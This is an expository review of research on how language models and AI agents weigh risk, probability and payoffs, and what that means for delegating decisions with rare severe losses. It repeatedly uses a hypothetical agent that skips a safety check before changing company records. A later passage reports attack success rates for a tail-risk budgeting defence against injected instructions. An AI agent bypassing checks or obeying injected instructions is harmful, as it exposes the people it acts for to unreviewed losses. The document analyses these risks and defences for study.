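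Neither of these experiments included a rare but severe failure. The tools and partners differed in how often they succeeded, but their failures were about equally bad, so the agent only had to choose the option that worked more often. In software work, a shortcut might save ten minutes in 99 releases out of 100 and cause 30 hours of repairs in the other. Its expected value would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,800 = −8.1 minutes per release. An agent that used it 50 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing a failure, and until it saw one, every lesson it wrote would favor the shortcut. Nakayashiki's design could test this with one change to the log, which would need to include a tool that nearly always works and how much damage its few failures caused.

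## Whether scale, reasoning training and RLHF reduce the errors

New models are usually larger than the ones they replace, with more reasoning training and different training on human preferences. OpenAI's models moved towards expected value between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6, but we can't tell from the trend which of these changes helped, because all three probably happened together. Knowing which helped matters to anyone who runs an agent on a small model to save money, or who tunes a model for their own business, because they change one of these without the others.

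Training can also change a model's choices without correcting the error. A model that becomes more cautious will do better on a bet that usually wins $1 and occasionally loses $30, but worse on one that usually loses $1 and occasionally wins $30. It may still weigh the probabilities as it did before. To reduce the error, training has to improve how the model combines probabilities with payoffs.

### Capability and expected utility

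Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a test that allows for differences in taste. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. From the choices, they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that this number varies from one answer to the next, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

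P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the two averages into a probability. Mazeika and colleagues then estimated the utility of lotteries in the same way. For a model that follows expected utility theory, a lottery L is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

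Suppose a model's utility is 0 for nothing, 0.7 for $50 and 1 for $100. An even chance of $100 or nothing should then have a utility of 0.5, so the model will prefer a sure $50. That choice is cautious but consistent, and the test doesn't count it as an error. If the lottery's measured utility is instead 0.42, as it would be with typical human probability weighting, the test counts the 0.08 gap as an error.

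The average gap between the two sides of the equation shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The same was true when models had to infer the odds themselves. For example, in more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates. The correlation between MMLU score and gap in this version was −0.68, so scores account for a little under half of the variation in the gap across models.

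Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but better data and more training also raise exam scores. Less capable models also chose less consistently, and noisy choices could widen the gap even if the models judged the odds correctly. An average gap is also a weak test of how models weigh rare events. People weight a 50% chance as if it were 42% and a 1% chance as if it were 5.5%. If the prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first error adds 0.08 to the gap and the second adds only 0.045, even though the second makes a 1% chance of the prize seem more than five times as valuable as it is.

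More capable models showed at least one human-like habit more clearly. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. As capability rose, the models' choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. People also discount the future hyperbolically, which can make them change their minds as a date approaches. Exponential discounting would keep their plans consistent.

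### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the other differences between models. Buchanan and Foster tested three such pairs in their portfolio experiment. The table gives the return, calculated from their estimates, that each model would need to switch from a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 30% standard deviation. A risk-neutral model would need only 5%. The last column shows how each model divided its choices between two portfolios that were identical except for their labels. An unbiased model would choose each label 50% of the time.

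| Model | Return needed | Average share for the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | about 14% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | about 9% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 8B | about 7.5% | 99% |
| Qwen3, 14B | about 7.5% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 8% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | about 11% | over 99% |

Model size had no consistent effect on risk preference. The larger Llama was closer to risk-neutral than the smaller one, the two Qwen models were about equal, and GPT-4o was more cautious than its smaller version. Greater size didn't remove the bias towards a label either, and the larger Llama had a much stronger bias than the smaller one. This bias is harmless when two portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it could decide a choice between two options of nearly equal value.

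### Training for good behaviour

Training a model to behave well can make it much more cautious with money. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained copies of a version of Mistral, a small open model, on questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers. The whole set had only about 180 questions, and they kept a quarter for testing. Each copy then decided how much of $10 to stake on a gamble with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake.

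The original model staked $6.98 on average. A copy trained to be harmless staked $5.00, one trained to be helpful staked $4.98, and one trained to be harmless, helpful and honest staked $1.82. The copy trained on all three qualities still staked the least when the models were told to love risk. Questions about harm often involve risk, but according to Ouyang and colleagues the questions used to train helpfulness and honesty did not, so the models weren't simply repeating advice about danger.

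The gamble has an expected profit of zero at any stake, so staking less doesn't lower the average profit. The training therefore changed the model's taste for risk, and this gamble can't show whether it also caused an error. Even the change in taste is uncertain for the harmless copy, which staked exactly $5 in all 100 trials, because staking half every time could just be a stock answer.

The models also divided money between an American share index and government bonds, given average past returns for each.

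| Model | Share of money in stocks, non-recession averages | Share in stocks, recession averages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7% | 43.3% |
| Trained on all three qualities | 34.9% | 4.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues warn that such caution could lead to severe underinvestment. This concern is fair for the first column, since stocks normally return more than bonds. But the recession averages in the second column cover the 2008 crash, so stocks probably had the lower expected return there, and a risk-neutral investor would have held none. If so, the trained model made the better choice in that column and also responded more strongly to the change in expected returns.

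One of their experiments tested beliefs rather than taste. The models read transcripts of company earnings calls and judged whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three qualities. The copies trained on a single quality predicted actual spending better than the original did, but the predictions of the copy trained on all three had no statistically significant link to it. The combined training may have damaged the model's judgment, or the model may often have declined to answer, since "no change" and "no information" both scored zero.

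*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) extended the work to five models, including GPT-4o. It reports that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. One gamble in this version has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Its expected profit is 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155, or 15.5 cents per dollar staked, so a model that stakes nothing out of $10 gives up $1.55 on average.

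Caution could still justify a low stake. By the Kelly criterion, a player with no other money would stake only 6.2% of the $10, or 62 cents. A model that judged gambles by how often they win would also stake little, so a low stake doesn't show whether the model is cautious or confused. A second gamble, with a 67% chance of winning 40 cents per dollar staked and a 33% chance of losing the dollar, could separate the two explanations. It loses about 6 cents per dollar on average, so a more cautious model should stake less on it too, while a model that had started to judge by the chance of winning would stake more.

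This training used example answers and, unlike RLHF, appears not to have included human ratings. RLHF may shift the errors in the same direction, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test it.

### Choosing a model's attitude to risk

Developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO) in place of RLHF. It trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used it to teach Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to match the risk attitudes of the people the models were answering for. Each training example paired an invented person with two statements about risk, one that suited the person and one that didn't. For a risk-lover, the preferred statement might be that risky bets are thrilling, but the training contained no actual gambles.

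Liu and colleagues then had the models consider gambles on behalf of new invented people. For people who avoid risk, such as a careful accountant, Llama's loss-aversion parameter rose from 0.32 to 0.55 and OLMo's from 1.03 to 1.09. Both changes were in the intended direction, but both values remained well below the usual human figure of about 2. Llama's also remained below 1, which means it still gave losses less weight than equal gains when answering for cautious people. The parameter for gains hardly changed in either model.

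The experiment provides almost no evidence about errors, because the prompt stated each gamble's expected value and required the model to switch exactly once between the gamble and a list of sure amounts, which ruled out inconsistent answers. Liu and colleagues also fitted a probability-weighting parameter, which would show whether the model misjudged the odds, but they did not include it in their tables.

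Buchanan and Foster had more success by training directly on choices. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with a given attitude to risk should prefer the first, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match that preference. On pairs not seen in training, the return the model needed to accept the riskier portfolio fell from about 14% to 5.1% when they aimed for near neutrality, and to 8.9% when they aimed for moderate caution. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of their estimates, but by their own standard errors both lie outside, by too little to matter in practice.

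Their first attempt at near neutrality also gave the model the intended attitude to risk but made its choices less consistent. One measure of consistency is how much adding a plainly worse third portfolio changes the relative appeal of the first two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the score fell from 0.92 before training to 0.36 afterwards, partly because the trained model chose more decisively, which magnifies any shift. When they also penalised inconsistency during training, the score rose to 0.95. A developer can evidently give a model the desired attitude to risk without making its choices coherent. The portfolios came with an average and a standard deviation instead of a list of outcomes and odds, so the model had no probabilities to misweigh.

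### Training on the results of decisions

Reasoning training usually rewards correct answers. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded models for the payoffs of their own choices. They used Google's open Gemma 2 models and a game in which the player has to discover the average payoff of each of several buttons.

Before any training, they tested whether the models favoured actions that appear often in the record. They filled the record of a ten-button game with random choices, then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button had given low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. This is some of the clearest evidence that size removes an error, though developers usually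 also train larger models on more text.

The bias differs from probability–payoff confusion because it depends on how often an action was taken, whether or not it won. Schmied and colleagues suspect it comes from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing patterns. An agent with this bias could keep using a tool just because its log contains many calls to that tool.

The largest model instead settled on the best button it had found so far and left about a third of the ten untried. Schmied and colleagues then asked it to work out which button to choose using a standard rule that adds a bonus for options with little evidence. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time.

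Training on payoffs weakened the small model's bias but didn't remove it. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. The share going to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8% to 35%, so most of the shift was to exploring rather than to the best known payoff. With many repetitions, the bias remained high. The improvement also depended on written reasoning, without which the trained model did little better than an untrained one that could reason before choosing.

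The largest model improved more from a much simpler change, which was having to try every button once at the start. It then came close to the performance of the standard rule without further training. It could use evidence fairly well once it had some, so its main weakness was collecting it.

None of these games had a rare large loss. A loss with a 1% chance per round would not occur in most 50-round games, even if the player chose the risky button every time, so a model that learned only within a game would often never see it. Training combines results from thousands of games, and the size of each payoff affects the reward, so training could in principle teach a model to expect losses that seldom occur in a single game. That would help an agent only if the losses in training resembled the ones it later faced.

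### When agents make the same mistakes

Preference training can also make copies of a model get the same questions wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, June 2026) compared published versions of the same models before and after DPO. Copies of each model chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. An error correlation of 0 means the copies' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

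| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The effect in the Princeton model is probably inflated, because the model was barely better than a coin toss before DPO and random mistakes don't correlate. The two Tulu models are better evidence. A further stage of training, which rewarded checkable answers, raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation by only another 0.03, within the margin of error.

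Begin and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.70, the formula gives about 1.4 for both ten agents and forty, so adding agents hardly helps. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.6% accuracy, while one copy alone reached 70.2%.

A high correlation isn't entirely bad. Two copies that always give the same answer to the same question have a correlation of 1 however accurate they are, so part of the increase may reflect more consistent answers, which Mikaelson and colleagues found in the newest models. DPO also made the larger Tulu model considerably more accurate, although asking several agents became less useful.

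Shared mistakes are especially dangerous with rare events. Suppose ten agents review a plan that contains a rare but ruinous flaw, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about 6 times in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the chance is about 14% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated errors. Experience also corrects the mistake slowly. If all ten agents treat a 1% risk as negligible, they may agree for a hundred decisions before the loss occurs, without the disagreement that would have been one of the few earlier warnings.

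The size of this effect for real forecasts is unknown. Questions about misconceptions tend to produce shared mistakes, and Begin and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong instead of comparing estimated probabilities. Some of the overlap is also not caused by DPO, since models from four different developers still had a correlation of 0.40.

### The comparisons that are missing

The idea that newer models no longer make human errors dates back to 2023. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites Hagendorff and colleagues and Chen and colleagues for the claim that human-like biases disappeared in models after GPT-3.5. Hagendorff's team used reasoning puzzles with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, not gambles, and compared models that differed in both size and training. The claim was too broad even in 2023, since Chen's team still found human-like answers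 in almost half of its experiments.

Comparisons across studies are also a problem because the methods change along with the models. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* found GPT-4o to be risk-neutral when it was asked what sure amount would be worth as much as a gamble. Buchanan and Foster found the same model to be clearly risk-averse when it chose between portfolios by answering with a single letter. A reader comparing an older model tested one way with a newer model tested the other way could mistake the effect of the question for progress.

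The best controlled evidence on reasoning comes from varying how much models reason when answering, rather than how they were trained. In the preference-reversal experiment, the same models were more consistent at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. Ge and colleagues compared training stages within one model family and found no systematic effect of the later stages. The trend towards risk neutrality in the GPT models is stronger than either result, but it comes entirely from comparing model generations.

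The controlled studies of preference training show that it can change how cautious a model is and make copies of the model err in more similar ways. None reports how the model weighed small probabilities before and after training, and none isolates the effect of RLHF with human raters. Increasing Gemma's size clearly reduced its tendency to repeat frequent actions, but no study here varied size alone and measured how models weigh a rare payoff.

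Researchers could fill much of this gap by testing the published versions of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 from several stages of training. They could offer each version the bet that usually wins $1, the same bet with a $300 loss, and the mirror image with a rare $30 win. If a stage of training only added caution, the model would become less willing to take each bet, but if it improved how the model weighs payoffs, the model would refuse the first two more reliably and accept the third more often.

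## What this means for delegating consequential decisions

Suppose a company lets an agent skip a safety check before it changes the company's records. Skipping the check saves $1 with a probability of 0.999, but otherwise corrupts the records, which cost $10,000 to repair. The expected value of each skip is 0.999 × $1 − 0.001 × $10,000, or about −$9. Yet the agent has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of skipping the check 500 times without a loss, which would leave the company $500 better off with no sign of a problem.

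### What a clean record can show

A success rate of 99.9% doesn't include the cost of failures. Suppose another shortcut also saves $1 but fails ten times as often, at a cost of $50 per failure. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $50 = $0.49 per use. A manager who ranked the two shortcuts by success rate would choose the first, even though it loses money on average.

A longer trial can help, but the length needed depends on the payoffs. Skipping the check breaks even if it fails once in 10,001 uses. At that rate, the probability of 30,000 uses without a failure is just under 5%, so the company needs about 30,000 clean uses before it can be fairly confident that skipping the check is profitable. A clean run of 500 is weak evidence. If the company initially considers failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely, 500 clean uses lower the probability of the higher rate only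 from 50% to 38%, and skipping the check still has an expected value of about −$2.85.

Few companies can supervise 30,000 trials, and a new version of the agent may make the earlier results irrelevant. Testing the agent on copies of records that tend to cause trouble, then estimating how often such records turn up, would require fewer trials.

A clean record can also make supervisors careless. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver had completed the route more than 70 times. Investigators found that she had been distracted by a phone, which they blamed for the crash, and called such lapses typical of "automation complacency". The car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. The paper concludes that human approval counts only if the person has the time and information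 to judge. A manager who has approved 499 skipped checks will probably approve the next one without examining it.

### What a good delegate should maximise

Neither a risk-neutral nor a risk-averse delegate would skip the check, because skipping it adds risk and loses money. The harder cases are gambles that have a positive expected value but could end badly.

Expected value is the best guide when decisions are small, numerous, independent and reversible. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. The average gain is $125 per toss, not the $250 they state. Many people would turn down a single toss. Over 100 tosses, the expected gain is $12,500 and the chance of ending up behind is only about 7%, so an agent that refused every toss would leave its owner worse off about 93% of the time.

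This argument holds only if the tosses are independent. If a single toss decided all 100 bets, the owner would have a 50% chance of losing $75,000. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a company that runs 100 agents may face more of this risk than it thinks.

The owner also has to stay solvent long enough for the average to matter. Suppose an action gains $20 with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise costs $10,000, for an expected value of about $10. A firm with $5,000 would need 250 successes before it could afford one failure, and there is a 22% chance that a failure would come first, so the firm could reasonably refuse. Irreversible harm is a similar case, because later gains can't restore a lost archive or an injured person. The expected value of a single decision also leaves out the value of waiting, which may bring better information.

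Even a risk-neutral delegate should often be cautious when nobody can estimate the chance of a rare loss well. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that skipping the check causes a failure once in 2,000 uses or once in 50,000. Skipping it loses $4.00 on average at the higher rate and gains $0.80 at the lower one, so its expected value is −$1.60. The loss from a failure is so large that the higher rate outweighs the lower one in this average.

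The same expected-value calculation is dangerous when a gain is large but rare, because a tiny probability that nobody can check could justify almost any stake. About half of the models offered all their money to play the repeated St. Petersburg game. A delegate that follows expected value therefore needs a limit on how much it can stake when the probability is poorly supported.

### Choosing for someone else

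Delegation also raises the question of whose attitude to risk the agent should follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between a proxy, which copies its user's attitude, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets. A personal assistant that sends emails in the user's name should probably be a proxy. An investment agent might work better as a tool, with the user choosing from a few versions.

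Copying the user is difficult because a person's attitudes can conflict. In one hypothetical comparison that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. A client who hates losing money in any given year may also badly want a comfortable retirement, and a proxy can't fully serve both wishes.

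Asking users to choose between imaginary lotteries is also a poor way to learn their attitudes to risk. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the results change with the sums, the probabilities and the context. They think asking people directly how willing they are to take risks gives a coarser but more reliable answer.

A delegate may not have to copy the client's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out three positions: a delegate may use any reasonable attitude, must use one particular attitude, or should defer to the client's. She imagines a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18, which averages 1.8 years. Suppose a doctor chooses the gamble for a cautious patient and it turns out well. The doctor has still taken away something the patient wanted if the patient values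 safety for its own sake, but not if they care only about years of life. Thoma finds the case for deferring strong if people value safety for its own sake, and doubtful if caution is only a means to other things.

Often the delegate doesn't know the client's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2017 that the delegate should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late.

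Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not of depriving them of a possible gain. An overcautious financial adviser, for example, can cost a client a lot of money. Treating that as the lesser mistake is already risk-averse, so the case for the rule is largely circular.

Buchak has since defended the rule by comparing a person's possible futures to different people, among whom the worst-off has the strongest claim. Buchak (2026) develops this connection between taking risks for one person and dividing benefits fairly among many. Thoma points out that the same reasoning would support caution even when the client's attitude to risk is known, but Buchak thinks the delegate should defer to the client in that case.

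The answer may also depend on how many decisions the delegate makes. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a self-driving car that must choose between two dangers. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. She expects many people would stay in the lane to rule out two deaths, and she considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But over a million such encounters, a regulator would expect about 3,000 deaths if the cars stayed in their lanes and about 2,000 if they changed lanes. Thoma argues that from the regulator's position the cars should be risk-neutral, because the overall results are almost certain to be better.

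How certain this is depends on the size of the advantage. In another of her cases, a rescue team can save one person for certain or take a 34% chance of saving three. Over 100 emergencies, the gamble saves 102 people on average, but there is about a 46% chance that it saves fewer than the safe choice. It would take more than 13,000 emergencies to reduce that chance to 5%.

The total also doesn't show how gains and losses are divided among people. If a developer's agent takes the $1,000 coin toss once for each of a million users, the average gain is $125, but about half the users lose $750 and the winners don't compensate them. Expected value is therefore a good default for a firm's own routine decisions, where one owner has all the gains and losses. When the agent risks a person's savings or health, that person's attitude to risk should count for more, and the agent should ask before taking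 a large risk.

### Separating the parts of a decision

An agent with the right goal can still combine probabilities and payoffs badly. One remedy is to have the agent estimate each outcome's probability and payoff separately, and let ordinary code multiply them and compare the options. The code should run outside the agent's control, since several agents in the football-betting experiment wrote the correct staking formula but never used it.

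*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports the closest test. Asking models for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate calls raised scores on hard science questions, but they stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question. The results were better on easier questions. With 1 point for a correct answer and 8 lost for a mistake, the average score across six models rose from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical exam questions and from −0.36 to 0.01 on a general-knowledge test. On these easier questions, separate calls prevented most of the losses but were at best barely better than refusing every question.

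When a correct answer earned 8 points and a mistake lost 1, separate calls slightly lowered the scores, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess was worth making. The model made the final comparison itself in these tests. Using code for that step would probably avoid many of those refusals, but the experiment did not include this.

Code can't correct a bad estimate, but changing how people ask for one can help. The models' final scores were better in 10 of 12 comparisons when the confidence question showed only the chosen answer, without the reasoning behind it. Seeing its own reasoning may make a model too confident in its answer.

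For rare losses, the main difficulty is estimating the probability. The code would approve skipping the check if the agent put the failure rate at 1 in 20,000, and reject it at 1 in 5,000. Few agents or people could tell those rates apart without a lot of data. It would be safer for the code to report the break-even rate, 1 in 10,001, and for the company to ask for evidence that the true rate is lower.

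A company can also ask an agent, in a separate session, what each option is worth, then check whether the agent chose the option it priced higher. Choices and prices often conflicted in the preference-reversal experiment, so this check might flag many decisions. The experiment did not test whether reviewing these conflicts leads to better choices. Agreement between choice and price is weak evidence of a good decision, because an agent with the wrong probability may get both wrong.

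An agent that learns from a record should also see the stated odds, particularly if the record is too short to include the loss. Ge and colleagues gave models either odds or past outcomes, never both, so their study can't show how a model would combine the two. Nakayashiki's tool experiment offers some indirect support, since misleading lessons did less harm when the log included a statement that failures were independent. But the experiment included no rare disaster, so it doesn't show that a model would give enough weight to one that appears only in the stated odds.

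Finally, the company should test the agent at the stakes it will face in use, since most of the newest models become more cautious with larger sums and some are more cautious on a person's behalf. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest comparing models by their average caution, how much it varies with the subject, and how sharply they switch from a gamble to a sure amount. They warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a real task. A simulation with the company's own tools and payoffs, including the rare losses, would be a better test than a lottery or a small live trial.

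### Limiting the worst outcomes

The company can also limit how much it could lose. If a backup limits the cost of corrupted records to $500, skipping the check is worth 0.999 × $1 − 0.001 × $500 ≈ $0.50. A working backup protects the company even if the agent has misjudged the odds. A hard limit on stakes would have blocked one football-betting agent's accidental bet of nearly all its money. However, a limit on each action doesn't limit the total loss, because one shared fault could corrupt 100 sets of records on the same day and cost $50,000.

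Conditional value at risk measures how bad the worst cases are. It is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For a loss L, with α marking where the worst cases begin, the formula is:

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ from α to 1 of F⁻¹(u) du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a share u of outcomes do not exceed. With α = 0.95, the formula averages the worst 5% of outcomes. For the skipped check, these are the 0.1% of cases that lose $10,000 and another 4.9% that save $1, so the average loss is (0.001 × $10,000 − 0.049 × $1)/0.05, or about $199.

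| Outcomes included | Average loss from skipping the check |
|---|---|
| All | $9 |
| Worst 5% | $199 |
| Worst 1% | $999 |
| Worst 0.1% | $10,000 |

A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at the cutoff. At 95%, it would show a $1 saving and omit the disaster.

A limit on conditional value at risk also allows bets that rarely win, as long as their losses are small. The earlier bet that usually loses $1 and occasionally wins $30 has an average loss of $1 in its worst 5% of outcomes, so it would pass a modest limit. A rule requiring a high success rate would reject it. A delegate could maximise expected value among the options within the limit, which should depend on how much the client can bear to lose.

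*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a limit of this kind in November for agents that work in several steps. Before each step, the system samples outputs the agent might produce and scores the danger of each, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the worst scores, giving more weight to the most severe. With equal weights, this average would be ordinary conditional value at risk. If the step would exceed what remains of a budget shared by the whole task, the system rejects it and has the agent try something else. After several rejections, it stops the task with a safe reply.

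Pan and colleagues built the system to resist attacks. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 followed instructions that an attacker had added to the user's prompt.

| How the system limited danger | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Average of the worst scores, with more weight on the most severe | 48.4% |
| The same, without the extra weight | 63.0% |
| Average of all scores | 77.8% |
| No budget | 81.3% |

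Limiting the overall average hardly helped, as expected if a few dangerous outputs are mixed in with many harmless ones. The full system also didn't reduce GPT-5.2's success at ordinary tasks. Oddly, the agent without this system fell for 69.8% of the attacks, fewer than in the last two rows. Something else in the design apparently made the agent more vulnerable, so comparing rows is more informative than any single figure.

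These results are weak evidence about accidental losses, because an attack often makes an agent do something that looks suspicious, such as sending private data to a stranger, while skipping a routine check may look harmless. Sampling can also miss a rare failure, as a short trial does. Even if the failure could appear in the samples, 20 samples would include a 1-in-1,000 event only 2% of the time. To protect against such events, the company would have to give the system the known odds and losses instead of relying on samples.

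### Telling caution from error

Many of the apparent errors in these experiments could be sensible caution. A model that turns down a favourable gamble with $10 million may be allowing for a client who can't afford to lose, and the people who trained it may have wanted that. If so, penalising every choice that doesn't maximise expected value would make it a worse delegate.

A sensibly cautious agent should make the same decision when only the wording of the prompt changes. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals sometimes depended on which option the prompt described first, which no client's attitude to risk could justify.

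It can be hard to tell whether a change to a prompt affects only its wording. In a farming scenario, Mikaelson and colleagues found that much of the variation in the model's choices came from adding a sentence that told it to maximise a particular quantity. That sentence specifies the client's aim, so a different choice may be correct. They tentatively suggest that models choose inconsistently when the prompt doesn't specify whether to maximise a quantity or be cautious. If so, stating the client's aim and how much they can afford to lose would help more than training the model to take more risks.

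An agent can choose consistently and still be wrong, so the company should also change the payoffs, as in the earlier test that raised a $30 loss to $300. If repairing corrupted records cost $100 instead of $10,000, skipping the check would be worth about $0.90, and an agent that weighs payoffs should become more willing to skip it. An agent that skips the check at both repair costs is probably considering only the success rate. An agent that refuses at both may be following a rule against skipping checks. The company might want that, but the refusals wouldn't be evidence that the agent can judge a risk.
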